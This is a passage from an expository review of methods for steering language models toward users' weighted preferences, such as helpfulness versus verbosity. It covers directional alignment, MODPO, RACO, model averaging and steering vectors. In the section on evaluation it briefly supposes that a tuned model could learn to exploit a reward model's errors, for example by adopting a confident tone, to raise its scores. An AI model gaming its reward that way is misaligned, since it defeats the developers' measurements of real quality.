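The training directions cover only an eighth of the full circle. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues left out positive angles because training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. That reasoning is weaker for ratings like HelpSteer2's, in which helpfulness and verbosity are almost uncorrelated. The range also excludes anyone who wants more detail than the most helpful answer contains. For example, an exhaustive summary at (75, 95) loses to A at 0 degrees but beats it once the angle passes 26.6 degrees, so a student who wanted the exhaustive summary would be outside the training range.

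At the other end, a reader in a great hurry might give up two points of helpfulness to avoid each point of verbosity. That corresponds to −63.4 degrees, which is also outside the range. Within the range, the procedure draws angles uniformly, so the exchange rates are not uniform. Half the training directions lie between 0 and −22.5 degrees, where avoiding a point of verbosity is worth less than 0.41 points of helpfulness, so users who mildly dislike long answers get as much training as all the others combined.

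### Ahead on its own reward model, level with DPO elsewhere

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues mainly compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, relative to the starting model. For the comparison, they used Zephyr-β, a Mistral-7B model that other researchers had tuned with DPO from the same checkpoint and on the same UltraFeedback prompts.

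They tested their model on 2,000 held-out prompts with ten directions, and averaged the helpfulness and verbosity scores for each direction. From the first round on, the resulting front showed more helpfulness than both DPO and SteerLM at the same verbosity, and each round moved it further out. The scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training responses.

The result is weaker evidence that directions work better than target scores. To choose targets for SteerLM, they took five levels of verbosity and paired each with the highest helpfulness score in UltraFeedback at that level. A score achieved on one prompt may be unachievable on most others, so this choice exposes SteerLM to the weakness they had described. Their own model also had four rounds in which the reward model was used to select the best of many samples, while the SteerLM model had none. The comparison therefore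 supports their whole training method but doesn't separate the effect of the direction from that of the selection.

On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Directional Preference Alignment did better than SteerLM but lost its advantage over DPO, doing only about as well. All the models won roughly 5% to 12% of comparisons. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. The benchmark also doesn't give the judge the direction the user chose. A low win rate at −45 degrees could mean that the model wrote badly, or that it wrote the short answer the user had asked for and the judge preferred a long one.

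Scores from the training reward model can show whether training failed by its own standard, as it would have if the front hadn't moved or if turning the direction hadn't changed the text. But a score can rise because the writing is better or because it exploits the reward model's mistakes. Suppose true quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the reward model's errors also have a standard deviation of 6. The best-scoring of 16 responses will then be rated about 15 points above average, but on average only half of that lead will come from higher quality.

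Held-out prompts don't remove this problem. They can show whether a model has memorised its answers, but a reward model that overrates a confident tone on one prompt is likely to overrate it on others, and a tuned model can learn to use that tone on every prompt.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) handled the same difficulty more strictly in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. In one experiment, they used the same reward models to pick the best of many samples and to grade the results. They called the sampling method an unfair oracle and left it out of the main comparison. Directional Preference Alignment trains a model to imitate that kind of selection, so it has a similar advantage when the same reward model grades it. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues treated two existing reward models as ground truth and used them to relabel the training data. The resulting scores measure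 how well each method learns a known preference, but not whether people have that preference.

### Directions outside the training range

Mao and colleagues ask what happens when a user's direction is far from those used in training. They define the preference coverage gap as the set of directions that are more than some small distance ε from every training direction. For Directional Preference Alignment, the gap covers most of the circle, at least in principle.

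Their remedy, Robust Preference Selection, needs no further training. Given a target direction, it picks five directions within 30 degrees of the target and prompts the model once with each. It then scores all five responses along the target direction and returns the best. The baseline differs only in using the target direction itself in all five prompts.

The appendix lists eight test directions, from (0.985, 0.174) at 10 degrees to (0.707, 0.707) at 45 degrees. All the angles are positive, so these users want more verbosity, whereas Directional Preference Alignment trained only on users who want less or don't mind. The tests lie outside the training range, and the distance grows with the angle. But they don't cover the theatre-goer at −36.9 degrees, or the reader at −63.4 degrees who wants extreme brevity.

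Mao and colleagues tested three models with about seven billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw both responses and the user's weights. For the model trained with Directional Preference Alignment, the neighbouring directions won 58.7% to 59.7% of comparisons on average, depending on the dataset. On UltraFeedback, the rate rose from 55.1% at 10 degrees to 69.1% at 45 degrees. For Zephyr-β, the DPO model, the averages ranged from 52.1% to 53.4%.

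They repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three per prompt, whose majority decided. These are the win rates of Robust Preference Selection on HelpSteer2:

| Model | Angle | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional Preference Alignment | 20° | 57.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| Directional Preference Alignment | 45° | 68.8% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
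| DPO | 20° | 53.6% | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| DPO | 45° | 54.5% | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Instruction tuning only | 20° | 58.9% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| Instruction tuning only | 45° | 94.3% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The workers found a clear gain at 45 degrees for two of the three models. At 20 degrees, their 50.6% for Directional Preference Alignment can't be distinguished from an even split, even if they judged all 518 prompts. They also used a definition of verbosity as suitable length, while the reward model that selected the responses scored the amount of text. A win at 45 degrees is therefore good evidence that people liked the response more, but weaker evidence that it matched the direction.

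The gains were generally smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and on HelpSteer the trend reversed, with the win rate for Directional Preference Alignment falling from 58.9% at 20 degrees to 52.2% at 45 degrees.

The coverage gap explains only part of this pattern. For a target at 10 degrees, neighbours within 30 degrees reach back to −20 degrees, well inside the training range. For a target at 45 degrees, they reach only to 15 degrees, which is still outside that range, yet the gain was largest at this target. The instruction-tuned model showed the biggest gain in the table, even though it had no training on directions and so none of its neighbours could be in a covered region.

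Variety could explain both results. Five different directions probably produce more varied responses than five attempts at the same one. If two pools have the same average score but standard deviations of 6 and 9, the best of five responses is about 7 points above average in the first pool and 10.5 in the second. Choosing the best then favours the more varied pool even if no direction is better trained than another. Repeating the baseline with more varied sampling, such as a higher temperature, would help separate the two explanations.

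### What the neighbourhood theorem assumes

Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem that, on average, the best response written for the neighbouring directions scores higher along the target direction than the best response written for the target. They assume that the model performs better at each neighbour, measured along that neighbour, than it does at the target, measured along the target. They also assume that scores change little when a direction turns by a small angle.

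These two assumptions aren't enough. A model that ignores directions and always writes summary B, with helpfulness 70 and verbosity 40, would score 80.6 along 30 degrees and 77.8 along 45 degrees. It would appear to do better at the neighbour, 30 degrees, but it writes the same summary in both cases, so sampling there gains nothing. Scores along different directions are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show where the model writes better.

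The proof works if one assumes directly that responses written for the neighbours tend to score higher along the target, since the best of five draws from better distributions is better on average. But the proof depends almost entirely on this assumption, which has to hold for every neighbour. If the five directions surround a target of 45 degrees, some of them lie further from the training range than the target does, and there is little reason to expect better responses from those.

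Mao and colleagues support the smoothness assumption by turning directions slightly and rescoring the same responses. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.98 to 0.99 after a turn of 5 degrees and 0.93 to 0.96 after 10 degrees. The method turns directions by up to 30 degrees. They warn that smoothness can fail where preferences change abruptly, as with a hard safety limit, and call the method a heuristic in such cases.

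The 30-degree radius was chosen through trial runs. For Directional Preference Alignment on HelpSteer2, it gave an average win rate of 60.8%, compared with 54.8% at 20 degrees and 57.9% at 40. Reducing the number of neighbours from five to three lowered the rate to 54.3%. A developer using another model or set of attributes would need to tune both settings again.

### A separate model for each weighting

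Another way to follow a user's weights is to fix them before training and train a separate model for each set of weights. The direct method is to run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of scores. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that needs less compute, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which extends DPO to several attributes.

DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal penalised model to get the score from the model's probabilities. The quantity c · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) equals the score of y plus a constant, where π is the model, π₀ is the starting model and c is the strength of the penalty. A language model's probabilities therefore imply a score for every response. DPO puts the difference between two of these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to fit recorded choices.

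With two attributes, the implied score is the weighted sum. Let L be the difference in implied score between two responses, d₁ and d₂ their differences on the two attributes, and w₁ and w₂ the user's weights. Then L = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, so

d₂ = (L − w₁d₁) / w₂.

MODPO first trains an ordinary reward model for the first attribute, and this reward model supplies d₁. MODPO then trains the language model by fitting the predicted d₂ to people's comparisons on the second attribute.

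Suppose the attributes are harmlessness and helpfulness, each weighted one half, and raters judged one response more helpful although it is two points less harmless. Before training, L is zero, so the formula gives d₂ = 2 and an 88% probability for the raters' choice. The example barely changes the model, because the response's lower harmlessness already offsets its extra helpfulness. If the more helpful response were instead two points more harmless, the formula would give −2 and a probability of 12%, and training would push the model strongly towards that response.

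In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. On safety data, it needed 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On long answers to factual questions, it needed 9.4, compared with 34.0. Its Pareto fronts were about as good or better. A developer still needs a new run for each weighting, so the six weightings in the safety experiment took about 24 GPU hours with MODPO, compared with 83 for reinforcement learning.

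The main experiments used two attributes at a time, and a smaller one used three. Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic graders. They list the weighted sum as a limitation, since real preferences may not combine linearly.

### When a training step helps one attribute and hurts another

Preferences for quality and brevity often conflict on the same pair of responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that the summary people judged better was the longer one in 60% of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. In those pairs, training on the quality label makes the longer summary more likely, while training on the brevity label makes it less likely.

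Their method, RACO, changes how training combines such demands. For each attribute, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's weights to better fit the comparisons on that attribute. If the gradient for quality is (1, 0) and the one for brevity is (−0.6, 0.8), then user weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of (0.68, 0.16). A small step in that direction improves quality at a rate of 0.68 but worsens brevity at a rate of 0.28.

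RACO adds a correction that favours the attribute doing worst. With the correction set to 40% of the length of the weighted step, the new step is about (0.51, 0.38). Quality still improves at a rate of 0.51, while brevity stays about where it was. To keep the correction from overriding the user's weights, RACO caps each attribute's share of it at that attribute's weight. If an uncapped correction mixed the two gradients in proportions of 0.4 and 0.6, the cap would reduce the second to the user's weight of 0.2.

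In each experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five weightings of two attributes. They used Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B for summaries, and 4-billion-parameter Qwen and Gemma models for safety. On the summaries, RACO improved both quality and brevity, while rival methods usually improved the attribute with the larger weight at the expense of the other. That test measured which of two existing summaries the model assigned a higher probability, not the length or quality of the summaries it wrote. In a further test on quality and faithfulness, two reward models scored newly written summaries, and RACO again achieved the best trade-offs between the two attributes.

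On safety prompts, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons against each rival across all four models. With less weight on helpfulness, it lost narrowly in several cases, and its lowest win rate was 43%. GPT-5.1 prioritized harmlessness regardless of the weights used in training, so the win rates measure overall safety performance better than they measure how closely the models followed those weights.

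RACO's weights also differ from a preference direction because they multiply the training losses rather than the scores. Suppose the better summary in a pair is also the longer one, and the weights are 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on brevity. The combined loss is smallest when the model's implied probability of preferring the better summary is 0.8, whether that summary is slightly better and much longer or much better and slightly longer. A user with a preference direction would treat those two cases differently. MODPO keeps the exchange rate between quality and brevity because its weights apply to the scores.

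Chen and colleagues prove that if training with RACO converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. The correction can still lead training to a better point of this kind, or help it make more progress in a limited time.

### One model for many weightings

Separate models become impractical when every user has different weights. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single model with the user's weights in the prompt. Its method, Multi-Objective Control, uses the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, whereas Directional Preference Alignment imitates selected responses. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, using eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for two pairs of attributes: humour with helpfulness, and harmlessness with helpfulness.

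The training objective combines the usual weighted sum of scores with a penalty when the average scores differ too much from the weights. A user who sets weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is therefore also asking for average scores near 0.8 and 0.2, which brings back a form of SteerLM's target scores. If a model could reach 0.7 on both attributes but a user's weights were 0.5 each, the penalty would push both scores down toward 0.5 while the weighted sum pushed them up. The strength of that conflict depends on how the developer scales the scores.

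He and colleagues compared their method with three others. Multi-objective RLHF trains a new model for each weighting, and rewarded soups merge the weights of separately tuned models. RiC (2024) converts the user's weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt, a way of keeping SteerLM's targets attainable. They compared the methods on hypervolume, where higher is better, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results perfectly follow the order of the user's weights.

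| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, humour and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The hypervolume for humour and helpfulness is more than twice that of any other method, but for harmlessness and helpfulness it is only about 10% larger. Most methods already order their results almost perfectly. RiC's tau of 0.78 corresponds to 6 of 55 pairs of settings in the wrong order. Even a perfect tau is a modest achievement, because tau doesn't measure how far the results move. SteerLM's toxicity control would also score 1.00, since each higher setting gave a higher toxicity score, although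 the scores spanned only 0.04.

The model also handled weightings it hadn't seen in training. The training set included both extremes, so every new weighting lay between two old ones. This tested interpolation, not the coverage gap that Mao and colleagues studied, where the test directions lay beyond the training range. Reward models supplied all the scores, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

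### Two attributes and small models

Most of this evidence concerns two attributes at a time. SteerLM's prompts included seven attributes, but its steering tests varied toxicity and humour separately. Directional Preference Alignment computes ten attribute scores but trains on two. MODPO and Multi-Objective Control include additional experiments with more than two attributes, but their main results concern pairs, as do all of RACO's.

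The models are also small by the standards of 2026. Apart from SteerLM, which used models with 13, 43 and 70 billion parameters, the experiments here with stated model sizes mostly used models with 4 to 8 billion. A larger model might follow an unfamiliar direction better because it interprets the instruction more accurately, or it might exploit a reward model's errors in more ways. The results for Mistral-7B don't establish either effect.

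The range of directions is harder to cover with more attributes. With two attributes, the directions within 30 degrees of a given one make up a sixth of the circle. If users may want more or less of every attribute, that share falls to about 1 in 78 with five attributes and 1 in 3,500 with ten. Five random directions per prompt sample an eighth of a circle densely but leave large parts of a ten-dimensional space unsampled. Fixing the sign of most attributes, for example by assuming that nobody wants less accuracy, would shrink the space considerably.

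Mao and colleagues point out that their method doesn't need to fill such a space. With d attributes, it could use 2(d − 1) neighbours, one on each side of the target along every perpendicular axis, or 8 for five attributes and 18 for ten. These neighbours are close enough to the target to meet the smoothness condition. But if training covered only a distant part of the space, the model may be no better at any of them than at the target.

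## Adding directions to a model's weights and activations

A model that takes directions in its prompt needs training examples from all over the space of directions, which grows quickly with the number of attributes. A simpler approach would be to learn one change to the model for each attribute and add the changes in whatever proportions a user wants. This requires a stronger assumption than linear scalarization, which only ranks finished texts. The changes must add up inside the network, so that combining a change for helpfulness with a change for brevity produces a model that is both more helpful and briefer.

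### Averaging models tuned for different rewards

An early version of the idea averages whole models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a language model for each reward, always from the same starting point, and then averaged the copies' weights:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

Each parameter in the new network is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the two copies, and λ sets the mix. Changing λ needs no further training, so two training runs are enough to produce a model for every mix.

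Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually gives a bad network. But copies tuned from one pretrained model stay close together, and the models on the line between them tend to work well, a property called linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues define this property to require that the averaged model score at least as well on every reward as the average of the copies' scores. Suppose one copy writes summary B of *Romeo and Juliet*, with helpfulness 70 and verbosity 40, and the other writes summary C, with helpfulness 50 and verbosity 15. The halfway model must then average at least 60 on helpfulness and at most 27.5 on verbosity. It might write a single summary in between, but average scores can't distinguish it from a model that alternates between B and C.

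In their main test, they tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise news and Reddit posts, with one reward model for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training for each weighting scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better than separate training, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Later methods, such as He and colleagues' Multi-Objective Control, have done better.

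Rame and colleagues also prove that if the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front, every user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards has an optimal mix among them. The proof assumes that users have linear preferences, so the method's success is not evidence that they do.

### One update per attribute

Tangent-Space DPO, which Erdogan introduced in 2026, learns an update for each attribute and tries to make the updates' effects add exactly. It relies on a first-order expansion, which approximates a network's output after a small change Δθ to its original weights θ₀:

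f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δθ.

The Jacobian, J(x), lists how fast each output changes as each weight changes. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, 2 and 3, and outputs their product, 6. Raising the first weight by 1 adds 3 to the output, and raising the second by 1 adds 2. If both rise by 1, the linear approximation adds these changes to 6 and predicts 11, but the real output is 3 × 4 = 12 because each change alters the effect of the other. Ordinary fine-tuning includes such interactions, while Tangent-Space DPO excludes them by training the approximation instead of the network.

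Erdogan trained two updates to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, τ_help on 6,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and τ_verb on 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2. A user mixes the two with the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. The network outputs a score for each possible next word, and only these scores add exactly. In Erdogan's tests the model always wrote the highest-scoring word, and one changed word can change the rest of an answer. The helpfulness and verbosity of the finished text therefore needn't change in proportion to the multipliers.

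The main test used 100 prompts from HelpSteer2 and scored the responses with the reward model from Directional Preference Alignment, counting lower verbosity as better. For comparison, Erdogan also trained the two updates with ordinary DPO and added those to the model. The table shows the results with λ₁ fixed at 1.

| λ₂ | Helpfulness, tangent-space | Verbosity, tangent-space | Helpfulness, ordinary DPO | Verbosity, ordinary DPO |
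|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 10.0 |

The tangent-space front is smoother. As λ₂ rises above 2, verbosity falls steadily and helpfulness falls slowly. With ordinary updates, both drop abruptly between 1 and 2. At a verbosity of about 24, the tangent-space model scores 46.6 on helpfulness, compared with 39.2 for the ordinary one.

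A second test measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the more helpful of two existing responses. Adding half the ordinary verbosity update to the full helpfulness update cut the rate from 80% to 40%. With tangent-space updates, the rate stayed at 79%.

Smaller differences in the reward scores are unreliable, because some settings appear more than once with different results. With only the ordinary helpfulness update, helpfulness is 31.5 in one series of tests and about 51 in two others. The tangent-space model at (1, 1) scores 51.7 in one series and 56.6 in another. That gap is as large as the range of helpfulness scores between the pure verbosity and pure helpfulness settings.

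The updates' names are also misleading at normal strength. The verbosity update alone gave a higher helpfulness score than the helpfulness update did (56.7 against 51.8), and its answers were wordier (59.8 against 55.1). It clearly shortened the text only when it was combined with the helpfulness update and applied at about twice its trained strength or more.

### Why nearly perpendicular updates prove little

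Erdogan compared the two updates layer by layer and found cosines close to zero, even closer with tangent-space training than with ordinary DPO. He takes this as a sign that the model keeps the two preferences separate. But two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.0003 for a block of 10 million weights, so unrelated vectors would also give near-zero cosines. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero on most graphs but would be about a hundred times the chance level.

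A useful baseline would be to train the helpfulness update twice, on different pairs of responses. If those two updates are also nearly perpendicular, the angle between the helpfulness and verbosity updates is weak evidence about how well the model separates the two attributes.

Perpendicular updates can also affect the same behaviour. In the tiny network, raising the first weight and raising the second are exactly perpendicular changes, yet both raise the only output. The comparison should therefore be between J(x)τ_help and J(x)τ_verb, which describe each update's effect on the output. Erdogan's second analysis comes closer to this comparison by looking for patterns shared by the two updates' effects on the model's activations. The correlations fell off faster with tangent-space training. This is better evidence of separation, although it still concerns activations rather than the finished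 text.

### One mix may not suit every prompt

Even if updates add perfectly, the best mix of them can depend on the question. A mix that leans towards helpfulness loses little safety on a harmless request, but it could be dangerous when someone asks how to break into a computer network.

*Evolutionary Soups* tests how much this matters. For each prompt, Kong and colleagues tried many mixes of models tuned for separate objectives and kept the one with the highest weighted score for a given user. They compared this with simply using the user's preference weights as the mix. For a user who weighted helpfulness and safety equally, choosing a mix for each prompt raised the average score from 0.582 to 0.655. The largest gains were 13.1% on this task and 24.7% on summaries.

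These figures probably overstate the need to change the mix for every prompt. Part of the gain could come from a better fixed mix, since equal preference weights don't necessarily call for an equal mix of models. Picking the best of many attempts also raises a score by luck. For users who cared about only one of three summary objectives, the simple rule already selected the model tuned for that objective, but choosing a mix for each prompt still added 4% to 19%.

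The paper's method uses a small network that takes the activations at each layer as input and sets how the frozen models are mixed at that layer. An evolutionary search finds a collection of these networks with different trade-offs, and the user's preference weights select one. On all three tasks, the method had the best average weighted-sum and Chebyshev scores among those that need no retraining for a new user. Using one mix for all layers did much worse. Separately trained models still had better weighted-sum scores on the assistant task, because mixing frozen models can't add abilities that none of them has.

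### How a steering vector works

Steering changes a model's activations, not its weights. At each layer, the activations are a list of several thousand numbers for each word or piece of a word. A steering vector is the difference between two averages of these lists, and the developer multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the activations at one layer. If formal responses averaged (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1), and with α = 1.5 an activation of (1, 4) would become (4, 2.5). The subtraction cancels what the two sets of responses share, such as their topics, but keeps every average difference between them, intended or not. This helps explain why the direction for a concept can depend on who writes the examples.

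In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this method and called the resulting directions persona vectors. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "be sycophantic" and "avoid sycophancy", along with neutral questions. The model to be steered answers the questions under both instructions. A judge removes answers that don't follow their instruction, and the two averages are computed from the rest.

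### Thirty-six writing traits

In a July 2026 study, Subbiah and colleagues applied this recipe to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 36 traits from PLUME, a benchmark of personalised writing. One of PLUME's imaginary users wants emails that are sarcastic, hyperbolic, informal and in the third person. GPT-4.1-mini scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. For each trait, the researchers searched for the layer and strength that gave the highest expression while keeping coherence at 75 or more.

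Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten traits that worked best in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, tweet style, third-person narration and conditional expressions were among the ten that worked worst in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the best traits affect the whole text and resemble how models already write. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector pushes equally at every word. Emoji worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

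They then used the same vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits weakened, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and section headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because a different judge, GPT-4o, rated the summaries and emails on a scale of −2 to 2. Even so, a strength tuned on questions about coffee or exercise can't be relied on to work for another task.

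### Two vectors, then four

Subbiah and colleagues compared five ways of combining two vectors, using the original questions and judge. The table gives the coherence of the text and the average change in trait expression compared with steering for one trait.

| Method | Change, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Change, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between the vectors, then add them | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
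| Add them at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost between 16 and 40 points. Only averaging at equal length kept coherence above 75, and it still lost more than 20 points at layer 20. On the summaries and emails, expression fell further with each added vector. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below, meaning the judge found little or no sign of the requested traits.

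Some of this loss comes from weaker steering. Averaging two vectors gives each one half its strength, and averaging four gives each a quarter. If the vectors are roughly perpendicular, the combined vector also gets shorter, falling from 71% of a single vector's length with two to 50% with four. That would explain why text steered by averages of equal-length vectors became more coherent as traits were added. Subbiah and colleagues accept that the strength probably needs retuning for each number of traits. But stronger steering can make text less coherent. The first two methods in the table usually kept the vectors at or near full strength, and they produced the least coherent text in Qwen and two of the three least coherent results in Llama.

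### More successful combinations

Overlap between vectors also causes trouble. If two vectors of length one have a cosine of c, adding both moves the activation by 1 + c along each. *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert writing in one small Llama model, so adding both moves the activation only 55% as far along each as intended. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. Adding both moves the activation 87% too far along each, which can weaken a trait. With the power vector alone, power-seeking peaked at half the usual steering strength and then declined.

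Ogasawara and colleagues instead describe each activation by how much of each vector it contains, and set those amounts directly, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. To measure interference between traits, they tracked how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of a second, overlapping trait. Their method reduced this variation from 1.51 to 0.83 on average.

In their experiment with warmth and sycophancy, Llama 2 7B Chat without steering chose the warm answer to 61.5% of multiple-choice questions and the sycophantic answer to 85%. Steering towards warmth and away from sycophancy by ordinary addition cut sycophancy to 51.5%, but also cut warmth to 30%. Their method gave the same sycophancy and 43% warmth, still well below the unsteered model's level. They found few training examples that were warm without being sycophantic, even though they had designed each example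 to show only one of the two traits.

ORBIT rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them. It finds the small space that contains the vectors for all the requested traits, then turns the part of the activation in that space towards a combined target without changing its length. It does this only at words where the activation points away from a requested trait. In one test, it raised casual style from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 and cut expert style from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence fell from 95 to 84.

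ORBIT also handled helpfulness and verbosity together. On 500 HelpSteer prompts, it reduced verbosity from 2.71 to 2.50 on a scale of 0 to 4 and left helpfulness at 3.47. MAT-Steer, a 2025 method that learns where to apply each vector, lowered helpfulness to 3.23 and made the answers wordier. ORBIT clearly succeeded here, but the effect was small, since verbosity fell by only about a twentieth of the scale. Success was also less even when more traits were requested. With three conversational tones at once, fewer than half of the requested tones improved in an average answer.

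Plain addition can also work if each vector is added at a suitable layer. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the answer's language with one for conciseness in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector worked best at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14, whereas Subbiah and colleagues had tried only layers 16 and 20. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and many combinations succeeded, but adding instructions such as "Answer in German" and "The answer should be brief" to the prompt generally worked better.

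In one of their successful examples, the model answers a question about vaccination and herd immunity with one line of faulty German that never mentions herd immunity. Their conciseness score measures only how much shorter the answer is, and a separate relevance judge only partly corrects for this.

### From a preference to a setting

The right multipliers for a preference direction depend on how strongly the model responds to each update, so they can't be read directly from the direction. The theatre-goer's direction is (0.8, −0.6), which suggests a ratio of 1 to 0.75 between λ₁ and λ₂ in Erdogan's model. The nearest settings he tested, (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.8), score about 8 along that direction, while (1, 5) scores 23.4.

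Steering can fail even when the user's preference is consistent. For example, a reader may consistently want rhyming summaries, but a vector rarely produces rhyme. In the *Evolutionary Soups* test, the best mix changed from prompt to prompt while the user's preference weights stayed fixed, so a change in the best mix doesn't show that the user's preferences have changed.

Preferences could be nonlinear even if the controls were perfectly additive. A reader who wants a summary of about 150 words could adjust a length control until the summary was that long. Another who wants detail only in helpful answers could change the setting for each answer. The controls would work for both readers, although neither has a fixed preference direction.

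When a model can't separate two attributes, we can learn less about its users. If its warm answers are nearly always sycophantic, a person who picks one may like the warmth, the flattery or both, and we can't tell which from that choice.

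## Recovering each user's direction from choices

Few people could state their preference direction as (0.8, −0.6), but their choices can reveal it. If the theatre-goer picks summary B over the longer A, their angle is probably below −12.5 degrees, where A and B tie. If they also pick B over the shorter C, it is probably above −38.7 degrees. These two choices narrow a range of 45 degrees to about 26. The inference can be wrong because people choose inconsistently. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the theatre-goer picks C over B 48% of the time, which would put the inferred angle on the wrong side of −38.7 degrees.

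This approach works only if a developer has already scored the attributes that matter to the user. A more ambitious approach learns the attributes and each user's weights together from many people's choices.

### One basis for all users

An ordinary reward model scores a response by the dot product of its embedding, e, with a fixed vector. The simplest personalized version gives each user u a separate vector θ_u, so the score becomes r_u = e · θ_u. In the reward model that several of these studies use, the embedding has 4,096 numbers, so each user's vector does too. PRISM, the 1,500-person study that PRISM-X followed up, has at most a few dozen comparisons per person, which is far too few to estimate a vector of that size.

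The low-rank model assumes that every user's vector is a mixture of the same K vectors. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix V, then θ_u = V w_u, and

r_u = e · V w_u.

V is the reward basis, which all users share, and w_u holds each user's K weights. The K columns of V turn each embedding into K scores, which serve as a reward vector, and w_u acts as a preference direction whose length isn't fixed at one. For 1,000 users, separate vectors would require 4,096,000 numbers. With K = 8, the basis requires 32,768 and the user weights 8,000.

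Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives the user's choice a probability of σ(Δ · V w_u), where Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training adjusts V and all the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain it. A language model can write too many responses for each to have its own column, so LoRe applies the basis to embeddings, which also covers responses that nobody has rated. One version of PAL, the ideal-point method, is a special case of the same formula.

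### Fitting a new user

When a new user arrives, the developer keeps V fixed. Each comparison then reduces to K numbers, the differences between the two responses on the K basis functions. Fitting w_u to the user's choices is an ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. Unlike the joint training of V and the weights, this regression has no misleading local optima.

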